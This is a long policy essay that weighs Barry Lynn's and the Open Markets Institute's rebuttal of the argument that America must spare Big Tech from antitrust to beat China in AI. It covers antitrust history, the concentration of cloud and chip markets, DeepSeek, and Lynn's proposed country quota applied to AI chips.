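# Barry Lynn's reply to the argument that America needs Big Tech to beat China in AI

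## The China argument and Lynn's charge that it protects Big Tech

Barry C. Lynn is an American journalist who directs the Open Markets Institute, a Washington research and advocacy group that campaigns against monopoly. For more than two decades he has argued that a few corporations hold too much power over American industry, trade and news. Executives at some of those corporations respond that if the United States breaks up or closely regulates its biggest technology companies, Chinese companies will overtake them, above all in artificial intelligence. Lynn and his institute call this a false choice that is convenient for the companies presenting it.

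Lynn became interested in monopoly through manufacturing rather than law. He reported from South America and the Caribbean for two news agencies, then edited *Global Business*, a magazine for managers of multinational companies. In a June 2025 essay for the Washington Monthly, he traced his concern to September 1999, when an earthquake in Taiwan interrupted shipments of computer chips and, within days, shut factories as far away as Texas and Germany. His first book, *End of the Line* (2005), was about this kind of industrial fragility. *Cornered* (2010) covered monopoly inside the United States. By *Liberty from All Masters* (2020), his main subject was Google, Facebook and Amazon, whose power he described to ProMarket that October as a direct threat to democracy.

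Until 2017 Lynn ran Open Markets as a programme within New America, a think tank that Google funded generously. New America dismissed him that August, and his team left with him to found the institute. The New York Times reported that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and a former chairman of New America, had complained after Lynn praised a European antitrust fine against Google. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, denied that Google had lobbied for the dismissal and blamed Lynn's failure to deal openly and collegially with the organisation. Morris (2017), in *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade*, saw "what appeared to be political pressure from Google". A Politico article, *Inside the new anti-trust battle against Google* (2017), traced the split to the six years Lynn's group had spent pressing Democrats to take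 up the break-up of monopolies.

Lynn belongs to the neo-Brandeisians, a school of antitrust thought named after Justice Louis Brandeis. Antitrust laws, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce, prohibit monopolization, anticompetitive mergers and cartels. Since the early 1980s American officials have judged most antitrust questions by efficiency and consumer prices. The neo-Brandeisians want the law to guard against private power as well. They have become influential enough to draw long rebuttals, such as the 5,000-word critique of the Open Markets Institute and its allies that Jonathan Chait published in *The Atlantic* in May 2026. The magazine declined to print Lynn's answer, and the institute published it instead as *Barry Lynn Responds to The Atlantic*.

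### The race argument

Big Tech here means Google (Alphabet), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, the five companies Lynn named in a 2024 cover essay for *Harper's*. The case for sparing them rarely appears in full, since its advocates tend to state one or two steps and leave the audience to supply the rest. Written out, it runs:

1. Leadership in AI will decide which country is the most powerful.
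2. Only very large companies can supply that leadership.
3. Those companies serve the American national interest.
4. Antitrust cases and regulation would weaken them.
5. Therefore the government should spare them.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a policy group, stated the first premise strongly at a congressional hearing. According to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (May 2026), he said that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win "not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". The second premise rests on money, because training and running such models takes enormous resources and the giants have them.

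The third part of the argument treats a company as a national champion, meaning one that a government protects or favours because people think the country's strength in an industry depends on it. Stoller's *How Autocracy Comes to America* described the belief behind the term, that national power grows with the scale that a nation's corporations can bring to world markets. To support the fourth part, the companies' defenders cite history. The R Street Institute's *Putting American AI Innovation First in Antitrust* repeats a warning from Rob Atkinson, the president of another think tank, that a long antitrust case crippled Xerox and let Japanese rivals take its market.

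Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that exemption from the law be the best way to protect what these companies contribute. The FTC made this point in its monopoly case against Qualcomm, a designer of mobile-phone chips whose defenders said that penalties would cost the United States its lead in 5G networks. If national security really required subsidising Qualcomm, the commission replied in a brief quoted by The American Conservative, Congress was free to do so, or "even exempt it from antitrust laws". Without disputing the premises, this reply leaves the decision to elected legislators, who would have to defend the subsidy or exemption in public, rather than to a regulator or court.

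### Who has made the argument

An early version of the argument became public by accident in April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. An Associated Press photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer for any senator who proposed a break-up: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, included the notes in an April 2023 history of the argument.

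Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said much the same publicly in May 2019. She told CNBC that Americans worried about the size of their own technology companies, but also about Chinese ones, with "the realization that these companies are not going to be broken up". She said she had heard this from Democrats and Republicans in private meetings, according to a Wired report excerpted in Boing Boing's *Big Tech*. Two days later Schmidt complained to *The Telegraph* that a Western "regulatory bias" gave China an advantage.

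Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. In 2021 the commission called for more federal research money and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers. When it closed that October, he and another of its leaders started a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which has described technology platforms as "tools of statecraft too powerful to ignore". That phrase comes close to the third premise, but it is not by itself a call for an exemption from antitrust law.

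The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, did ask Congress to hold back on antitrust legislation. In September 2021 it published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills posed security risks. The CCIA argued that one bill would force American companies to share data and connect their services with outsiders, including foreign ones, and that another would restrict American companies' acquisitions while leaving foreign rivals free to buy. Twelve former security officials later made similar arguments in a letter. President Biden had already taken the opposite position in his July 2021 order on competition, in which he wrote that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

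After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the argument spread to AI companies and their investors, most of them outside the five giants. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces it through their advertisements, essays and lobbying papers. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies data and AI services, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the administration's AI plan, to support requests ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. Their version of the argument was less about antitrust than about safety rules, including state AI laws, and government help.

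Google revived the China argument in antitrust in April 2025, as the hearing on remedies for its search monopoly opened. The company argued that the break-up the Justice Department wanted could hurt the American economy in its contest with China. The Tech Oversight Project's *Don't buy what Google is selling* (2025), a campaign memo, replied that monopolies are themselves a security threat. The dispute resumed in 2026, when Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced a bill to restrain the largest platforms and an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *When rare bipartisanship threatens US tech leadership* (2026), attacked the bill.

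### Lynn's charge

Lynn published his most direct reply within days of the Sandberg and Schmidt interviews, in the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter, May 30, 2019*, written with his colleagues Phil Longman and Matt Buck. They wrote that Sandberg had used "a talking point that other platform monopolists are increasingly using", and that in most instances it "presents a false choice". They argued that if Facebook were made to sell WhatsApp and Instagram, Americans could still use both services, while Facebook would hold less of the personal data that helped it dominate online advertising. They proposed countering Chinese monopolies with antimonopoly rules in international trade.

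This is milder than an accusation of bad faith. The phrase "talking point" hints at one, but the writers soon turned to whether the argument was sound and acknowledged that people outside the companies found it persuasive. They quoted Senator Mark Warner, who feared that if Congress were to "chop off the legs of Facebook and Google", Chinese companies might replace them. They also noted that the French and German finance ministers had called for European champions on similar grounds.

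Lynn does not make the charge in much of his other work, including his Senate subcommittee testimony *Competition Policy for the Twenty-First Century* (2021) and his long 2025 essay in *Washington Monthly*. He writes about China mostly as a danger in its own right. In *Antimonopoly Power* (2021), an article for *Foreign Affairs*, he blamed the failures of world trade on control by "a few corporations and countries", and described monopolists working with foreign governments to move whole industries to China. On that account, the Chinese threat is real rather than an alibi invented by Big Tech, and monopoly helped to create it.

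Shortly before the 2024 election, Hendrix (2024) asked Lynn in *From King James to Google* what a Trump victory would mean. Lynn predicted that the state and the big platforms would blend into "something that looks a lot like China". This challenges the third premise, because a company that fuses with the government may add to the state's power while leaving citizens less free.

The Open Markets Institute is more specific about AI than Lynn is. Its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), a report he co-wrote, proposes regulating cloud computing as a public utility and undoing the partnerships through which large companies have gained influence over AI developers. The institute's March submission to the White House, the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), promises an AI industry "that leads the world and secures US national security".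 People who argue that America needs Big Tech to beat China have the same goal, but the institute would pursue it differently.

Others have made the accusation of bad faith more bluntly. AI Now wrote that industry interests were "cynically" promoting the argument against antitrust. The right-wing Heritage Foundation told policymakers in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring* to look past "specious national security arguments". Ganesh Sitaraman, a Vanderbilt law professor and ally quoted in Lynn's newsletter, was more careful in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He granted that the worry about China deserves a serious answer, but argued that it gets matters backwards.

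### What the lobbying proves

There is plenty of evidence that companies pay to spread the argument. Politico found that all twelve former officials who signed the 2021 letter had ties to organisations with Big Tech links or funding. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a state safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that later raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that the fund said would help China. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", a supposed crash programme to build human-level AI, while he was seeking billions in public funding.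 One official later judged that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Perhaps more telling, each company's conclusion fits its business. Anthropic, which builds AI models, says that beating China requires tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by selling them widely. Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, writes that China is "a useful bogeyman" until Big Tech wants to sell there. Still, the two companies can disagree in good faith, and each may have come to believe the position that suits its business.

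None of this shows that the campaign worked. A conservative advocate writing in The Washington Times says the antitrust bills failed because the national-champion argument won over many Republicans, but that is an advocate's interpretation, and bills stall in the Senate for many reasons.

Not everyone who believes the China argument has something to sell. Bateman (2019), writing from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, warned in *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* that antitrust action could put national security at risk, but he also called the debate about Silicon Valley's influence long overdue. In September 2026 the usual roles partly reversed when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, and President Trump dismissed it, saying the United States must beat China. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*,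 suspects the executives of trying to put off regulation. He may be right, but if so, they were no longer using the China argument to do it, although Trump still was.

A speaker's interest is a good reason to discount claims the audience can't check. When the CCIA says that opening its members' systems would endanger security, it relies partly on knowledge that only those companies have, so Congress should want an independent engineer's opinion. Interest matters much less when outsiders can check the claim, as they can with Sandberg's implication that Beijing leaves its giants alone. AI Now points out that Chinese regulators have since pursued Alibaba and Tencent under antitrust law. The regulators fined the companies rather than breaking them up, so her statement is still literally true, but the contrast she drew with Washington looks much weaker. Some scholars read the fines as a way of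 steering the companies toward state goals, which would do little to reassure an American official worried about China.

The same rule applies to Lynn. A think tank that received money from Google dismissed him, and an opponent could say he has held a grudge ever since, but it would not follow that Google is harmless. Likewise, proof that Meta or Google profits from the race argument does not make any of its premises false, so Lynn still has to refute at least one. He and his institute have largely not contested the first, so his case depends on the other three. The second matters most, because if smaller companies can do the same work, weakening the largest ones does the country little harm.

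## Does protecting large companies produce better AI?

Lynn answers the second premise with the history of American manufacturing. In *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that from the mid-1930s until the early 1980s Washington aimed to have at least four makers of any good. Competition among four or more, he wrote, brought "faster innovation", better quality, lower prices and spare capacity for emergencies. If he is right, the country got its inventions by keeping many manufacturers in competition, and protecting a few large companies is unlikely to produce more.

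Lynn offered no figures and cited no study. To establish that the policy existed, historians would first have to find the number four, or something like it, in the records of the antitrust agencies and military purchasing offices. They would also have to explain large exceptions such as AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system throughout the period, and IBM, which dominated mainframe computers for much of it.

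Economists would then have to show that the policy caused the innovation. They could compare patents or productivity in industries that had four or more makers with those in industries that had fewer. They would need to allow for the other advantages American industry had in those decades, such as military research money and the wartime ruin of competitors in Europe and Japan. Until someone does this work, the four-maker claim is a plausible reading of history but too untested to support strong conclusions.

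### The institute's evidence on AI

The Open Markets Institute applied the argument to AI in its March 2025 submission to the White House, while officials were still drafting the federal AI Action Plan. It objected that the proposal "equates innovation with protection of US monopolistic technology companies", and named the same five companies as Lynn. When the White House published the plan that July, R Street liked it but complained that the administration's own antitrust agencies were still trying to dismantle the companies leading AI development.

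The institute said that Google, Amazon and Microsoft held two-thirds of the world's cloud computing market, the business of renting out computers over the internet. It cited Synergy Research Group's *Cloud is a Global Market* (2024), and the figure has held up fairly well. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported Synergy's shares for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, a total of 61%. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gave the three a combined 67% for the quarter before. A six-point drop in three months would be large, so the two figures probably measure slightly different things.

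The figure for chips has a bigger problem because it measures the wrong market. The institute wrote that Nvidia held 90% of the market for graphics processing units, which it described as the chips that equip data centres for AI. Its source was a GuruFocus news story, *NVIDIA Crushes Rivals* (2024), based on research by Peddie (2024) that counted graphics boards for personal computers. Nvidia did dominate AI chips as well. The institute's own 2024 report put Nvidia's share of the most advanced chip designs at roughly 80 to 95%. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of the AI chips it designs for itself.

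Epoch AI's figures would have supported the institute's case better than either of its own. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Concentrated ownership does not by itself mean less invention. To link the two, the institute wrote, without a footnote, that "empirical research shows" dominant companies to be less innovative than start-ups, because bureaucracy discourages them from taking risks.

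The institute had set out its reasoning at greater length the year before in *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report written with support from the Mozilla Foundation. In it, von Thun and Hanley (2024) explained how a large company can neutralise a rival without buying it. A start-up needs more computing power than it can afford. A cloud company supplies the computing power and some money, and in return gets a stake in the start-up, a large customer and early or exclusive use of its models. Neither partner then has much reason to compete with the other. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI on such terms, and Google and Amazon together had put $6 billion into Anthropic.

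An "acqui-hire" goes further, with the large company recruiting a start-up's leaders and engineers without buying the start-up itself. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection AI's chief executive and much of its staff this way. Big Tech has also bought start-ups outright, and von Thun and Hanley cite a count of nearly 100 AI start-ups acquired between 2010 and 2023.

Their evidence that these deals reduce innovation is weaker. They expected partners to shelve products that compete with each other, but their footnote cites a 2022 law review article by Hanley himself. Their example is Cortana, a voice assistant that Microsoft retired after launching Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, but companies also retire products because they have something better. Google has also kept building its own leading models while funding Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

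The best-known research on "killer acquisitions", in which a company buys a rival to shut its project down, is about medicines. A ProMarket article applies it to AI, citing a study of pharmaceutical deals by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma. The comparison is awkward because a drug is a distinct project, and outsiders can often see whether the buyer has dropped it. After an acqui-hire, the engineers usually keep working, and nobody can observe what they would have built on their own. Kazimirov, also writing in ProMarket, suggests that regulators look for circumstantial signs: how similar the two companies' products were, whether the buyer paid a premium, and whether it later discontinued the product.

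Support from outside the antimonopoly movement came from security analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who do not dispute the goal of beating China. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* warned that large incumbents could keep inventive newcomers off the market, and that waiting too long to act could leave the United States at a lasting disadvantage. This warning is also a forecast.

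### The argument for size

Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) made the fullest case for the opposing view. In ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China*, he argued against Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. He answered the neo-Brandeisians as a group and did not mention Lynn.

Atkinson argued that, because of the federal debt, Washington cannot afford to subsidise its industries as Beijing does, so private companies will have to pay for the research themselves. In 2021 the five Big Tech companies spent more on research and development than the 81 largest Chinese spenders combined, and Amazon alone spent more than all of Canada. He acknowledged that start-ups matter too, but said many are "sitting ducks" for Chinese competitors because they lack scale and ample funding.

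The sums have grown since. R Street put Big Tech's planned AI investment for 2025 at $320 billion. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to make capital investments of $720–740 billion in 2026 and spent over $210 billion of that in the third quarter.

Money does not guarantee invention. Von Thun and Hanley point out that Meta lost over $40 billion on its virtual-reality division. But building the best AI models has required computing power, and the United States has far more of it than China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies owned. American limits on chip exports explain part of that gap, but the lead also required American companies to buy the chips, and Big Tech bought most of them.

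R Street also defends the acquisitions that worry the institute. Investors fund start-ups partly because they hope to sell them to a giant, so banning such sales could mean fewer start-ups. Regulators would have to weigh that serious risk against the loss of rivals through these sales, and neither side has measured both. Even R Street wants the agencies to pursue particular violations by the companies, though it wants them to stop treating size as an offence.

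*The Missing Rival*, from the International Center for Law and Economics, objects that regulators define the market around a handful of American companies and leave out China, one of the fastest-growing sources of competition. This is a good point about AI models, because a customer unhappy with OpenAI can download a Chinese model instead. It is a weak point about cloud computing, because Alibaba has 4% of the world market and Synergy's analysts treat China as a separate market with its own leaders.

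In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the scholars Goldstein and Salib answer Lynn's ally Ganesh Sitaraman and reject the idea that AI tends towards monopoly. They argue that each further gain in a model's ability takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a competitor with far less of it falls only a little behind. Better methods also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so although the best model in the world is very expensive to train, an equally good one is cheap six months later. They add that some market power may even help, since the hope of temporary profits gives companies a reason to invest.

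If Goldstein and Salib are right, regulators have less to fear from the leading AI developers. But the race argument is weaker too, because all this spending buys a lead of about six months. Their analysis also covers only models, not chips or cloud computing, which concern the institute most.

### The old antitrust cases

Both camps appeal to history, and often to the same cases. In a March 2024 speech at the Carnegie Endowment, Khan said that "lumbering monopolies" do not produce the breakthroughs that hungry start-ups do. She argued that the government's suits against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft had opened the way for new American companies. Her contrasting example was Boeing, which absorbed McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners, in 1997 and later became notorious for faulty aircraft.

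ITIF considers the suits a disaster. In the 1950s the Justice Department made RCA, then the world's largest consumer electronics company, give away its patents, and Japanese manufacturers took advantage. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had to license the transistor cheaply to any company that wanted it, including Siemens and Ericsson. The later break-up of AT&T led to the decline of Bell Labs and let foreign companies take over the market for telephone equipment. IBM escaped a break-up, but the threat of one made its managers timid.

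Harm to a company may still help the country, depending on who takes its business. RCA and Xerox lost business largely to Japanese companies, which supports Atkinson's argument. IBM's caution hurt the United States much less, because many of the companies that overtook it, including Microsoft and Intel, were American.

AT&T is a mixed case. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) studied one part of it, the 1956 settlement that forced the company to license its patents for free. They found a lasting rise in innovation in other industries but no effect in telecommunications, where AT&T could still shut competitors out. This is much better evidence than the anecdotes on either side. It suggests that opening up a monopolist's technology can increase innovation if newcomers can also reach customers.

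Atkinson's account of Microsoft also has a weakness, because it dates the case's effect from the end of the suit rather than from its start in 1998. He argues that the case cannot have made room for today's giants because the settlement won final approval only in June 2004, and by the end of that year Facebook existed and Google had gone public. But a company can grow cautious long before a court is finished with it, as Atkinson himself says of IBM, whose case never produced a judgment against it.

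Lynn's own article describes another cause of RCA's losses. During the early Cold War, he wrote, Washington deliberately gave its allies large parts of the American market for cars and even electronics, to bind them together against communism. Antitrust was one of several policies that helped Japan, and nobody in the present debate proposes giving China part of the American market in the same way.

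Boeing is the closest example here of a protected national champion, and its record should worry anyone who wants more of them. But it is only one company. It has also competed with Europe's Airbus since the 1970s, so a lack of rivals cannot fully explain its decline.

### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It came close to the best American models of its kind, reportedly at a fraction of the cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which, according to Fortune (2026), relied on lean training and efficient energy use rather than heavy spending. Critics suspected hidden costs and secret supplies of Nvidia chips.

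Khan took R1 as a warning that American giants had grown complacent while shielded from competition. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, agreed with her in Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025). He observed that Beijing had picked Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba as its champions, but DeepSeek, an outsider, had beaten them. Google's engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, but managers held it back, possibly because they feared it would hurt the company's search business.

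Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) drew the opposite lesson in *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025). He recalled that Khan and her allies had said newcomers could never match the data and computing power of large companies, and argued that DeepSeek had just done it without help from any antitrust agency. He concluded that seemingly insurmountable barriers "are always temporary".

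Neither reading quite fits. Google's delay is good evidence that a dominant company may hold back an invention that threatens its profits. But Google also invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, so a giant's research can pay off even if others make the first great product from it. Jamison generalizes too quickly from one market to others. DeepSeek's success in building a model is little evidence that a newcomer could break into online search or advertising, where Google has had decades to gather users. The antitrust cases are mostly about those markets.

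Later events make Jamison's "temporary" look optimistic too, because a small company could enter the contest cheaply but staying in it was expensive. DeepSeek at first refused outside money. Lin (2026) reports in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that by June 2026 it was in advanced talks to raise $7.35 billion, led by a state-backed fund, because it was short of computing power.

DeepSeek also drew on its competitors' work. It studied models that others had published openly, as Wheeler says. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

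It is hard to tell how much of China's progress distillation explains. Lin describes it as one of several tactics, along with smuggling chips and getting more out of limited computing power. The more it explains, the weaker R1 is as evidence that small outsiders out-invent large companies. But distillation is also a bad reason to spare large companies from antitrust, since a Chinese company can copy an American model just as easily whether or not its developer is protected.

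### Competition in China

David Lin, a former CIA analyst, describes fierce competition among China's AI companies, whereas people who make the race argument tend to picture China as a single competitor backed by the state. Lin advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt helped to start, so he is an unlikely source of support for Lynn. ByteDance cut the price of one of its models by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Companies poach one another's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments back rival companies. Lin thinks market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has.

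This rivalry helps explain why Chinese companies publish so many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With limited computing power and little hope of charging high prices at home, they give models away to win developers abroad. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between their best models and the American ones at two to three months, down from more than a year.

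All this makes it harder to claim that America needs protected giants because China has them. But Lin believes the price wars reward efficiency and quick release over basic research, and Beijing has begun urging companies to compete on quality instead of price. Beijing is also drawing the winners closer to the state. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots.

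### Start-ups on rented computers

Two of the leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as start-ups, which is strong evidence against the idea that only Big Tech can build the most advanced models. Along with Google and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI, they give the United States three or four makers of such models, which is close to Lynn's old standard.

But OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from other companies. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. So the second premise is mostly right about who has been paying for the computers, even though it is mostly wrong about who can build the models.

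Lynn's opponents can also argue that much of the money comes from the businesses that the antitrust cases threaten. In late 2026, Google's cloud division was taking in revenue at a rate of $123 billion a year, but Google planned capital investments of about $200 billion. Search and advertising presumably cover much of the difference. A remedy that cut deeply into those profits could slow the building of data centres unless outside investors stepped in. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that newcomers such as CoreWeave and Anthropic were already bringing more investment into the market, although he expected many of them to struggle to make a profit.

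## Does concentration make the country safer or weaker?

Most of the advanced chips in those data centres come from one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of them in Taiwan. Lynn used TSMC as a leading example in his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article, where he argued that concentrated production exposes the United States to disasters and blackmail. The article gives a reason to doubt the race argument's third premise, that Big Tech serves the national interest, although most of its examples concern factories rather than the five companies.

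### How dependence builds up

Lynn wrote that monopolists "strip out redundancies in order to reap profits". In his account, spare capacity such as a second supplier or a half-idle factory costs money and earns little in a normal year. A monopolist can do without it because its customers have nowhere else to go.

Manufacturers used to make many of their own parts and serve one country or region, so a breakdown did limited damage. In the 1990s, after the World Trade Organization opened and Washington began lifting restrictions on trade with China, companies built international networks in which one plant might supply everybody. An accident at such a plant can stop production on several continents. A government that controls the plant can demand concessions by threatening to cut off supplies. A country that has lost its spare factories cannot quickly raise output in a war or a pandemic.

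The history of aluminium supports the first step. Laskai and Foster, in an essay on antitrust and national security, describe how Alcoa used its monopoly to hold down capacity before the Second World War. When military orders arrived, the country ran badly short of the metal, and new plants required massive investment.

But Lynn's first book suggests that competition removes the spare capacity. Mark Levinson, who reviewed it for The American Prospect, explained that once one company in an industry turned to cheap outside suppliers, price pressure usually forced its rivals to follow. Dell and Hewlett-Packard were rivals when the 1999 earthquake cut off their chips. According to Lynn, Dell's executives had not known that key parts came from a single supplier in Taiwan. Lynn could answer that competing buyers had created a monopoly among their suppliers. If so, more competition among computer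 makers would not have protected them.

### Companies and countries

Lynn uses "concentration" both for an industry that a few companies control and for one located in a few countries, but the dangers differ. If ten rival chipmakers all built their factories near Taipei, one earthquake or blockade could stop them all, even though none had a monopoly. A single chipmaker with factories in ten countries would survive the earthquake, but it could still overcharge its customers.

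TSMC is an example of both corporate and geographic concentration. Lynn wrote that it made almost the whole world supply of certain chips, much of it in Taiwan, where earthquakes and political conflict are both risks. In April 2021 Ford expected to lose half of its second-quarter output, which Lynn attributed to shortfalls at TSMC. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would do far more damage, even if TSMC had several Taiwanese competitors.

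Apple, Disney and Nike, by contrast, depend on China for both supplies and sales. Lynn wrote that Beijing had used its control of components and profits to coerce them into promoting Chinese propaganda and strengthening the Chinese state. He gave no details, but there is plenty of evidence about Apple. The Heritage Foundation reported in 2022 that Apple assembled nearly every iPhone, iPad and Mac in China and earned almost a fifth of its revenue there. In 2017, Apple agreed to move Chinese users' iCloud data, along with the encryption keys, to servers inside China.

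Breaking up Apple would not by itself end its reliance on Chinese factories. A court could separate the App Store from the phone business, but the phone business would still assemble its phones in China. Breaking up Google would not move a chip factory out of Taiwan either. Lynn's earlier proposals distinguished between companies' market share and dependence on any one country. In *End of the Line*, according to Levinson, he wanted to stop any global company from controlling more than a quarter of an American market, and separately to limit how much importers could buy from any one country. In 2021 he again proposed a limit of a quarter, but applied it only to countries.

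### The 25% quota

Under the 2021 plan, no country could control more than about a quarter of the manufacturing capacity that supplies American demand for an essential good, component or service. Suppose Americans buy 100 units a year and one country supplies 90. That country could supply only about 25, and suppliers elsewhere would have to increase their output from 10 to about 75.

Washington would enforce the limit with stiff tariffs on imports from any country that exceeded it and penalties for companies that failed to diversify. Lynn would start with industries that support many others, such as electronics and chemicals, and eventually cover every product.

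It is unclear whether the limit would apply to the United States. Lynn wrote "no country", but the Open Markets Institute's press release, *Open Markets' Barry Lynn Publishes "Antimonopoly Power" in Foreign Affairs*, has "no other country". If it does apply, at least four countries must share each market. If it doesn't, all 75 units could come from American factories, so a plan meant to spread production out could concentrate it at home. Lynn warned that protectionism could make Americans less safe in this way, though he also wanted the country to be able to make nearly all of its own military hardware, drug ingredients and masks.

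Lynn cited as a precedent the quotas and tariffs that the Reagan administration used in the mid-1980s against Japan's bid to dominate the computer industry. The libertarian Cato Institute disputes that this policy succeeded, and says the semiconductor agreement with Japan imposed immense costs on Americans for little or no gain. Laskai and Foster credit the American chip industry's recovery partly to SEMATECH, a research consortium that fourteen chipmakers formed with the federal government in the same decade. Because both policies were in place, the recovery is poor evidence for either one alone.

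### What the quota would do to AI

For advanced chips, Lynn proposed that Washington spend six months raising tariffs on Taiwan and fines on every company that imported TSMC's products. He wrote before the AI boom and did not mention AI chips, so applying his plan to them is an extrapolation. But Cheng (2026) reported in The Nation that Taiwan makes an estimated 90% of the world's most advanced chips. If American buyers depend on Taiwan as much as everyone else does, their situation is almost exactly the one in the example above.

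Lynn acknowledged that new factories can take "a year or more" to build. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests a much longer wait. The company announced the project in 2020. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that, after five years of construction, the first factory was still increasing its output. The second should begin volume production of more advanced chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

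So if Lynn's plan had taken effect in 2021, the penalties would have started years before the American chips arrived. If importers had obeyed the quota strictly in the meantime, supply would have fallen from 100 units to 35, with 25 from Taiwan and 10 from elsewhere. AI developers would have had to train and run their models on about a third of the new chips they wanted. In practice, many would have paid the tariffs and fines or built their data centres abroad.

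Lynn expected the costs to consumers to be "minimal and short-lived". He reasoned that manufacturing makes up a small part of the final price of most products, and that competition would soon improve quality and lower prices. Even if the higher costs turned out to be permanent, he thought the added security would be worth it.

Lynn's point about manufacturing holds up fairly well for AI chips, because Nvidia charges its customers far more than it pays TSMC. Even if a chip cost much more to make in Arizona, the price of a data centre might not rise much. But this applies only once the Arizona factory exists, and until then the main problem is the shortage of chips.

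In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those bound for American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reported that $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of the year. A 25% tariff on all of them would have come to nearly $36 billion. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, cites an estimate that ending the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. The estimate comes from the CCIA, the trade group that lobbied against the antitrust bills, and may well be too high, but even half that cost would be hard to call minimal.

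Lynn's rule would also undermine its own goal, because the government would end up taxing the equipment that the replacement factories need. Rhodium Group's *Trump Has a Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* warns that the chip tariffs under study in Washington could extend to manufacturing tools, including the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, which print the circuits on advanced chips. A quota on every essential component would eventually cover those machines too, because only the Netherlands makes machines that advanced.

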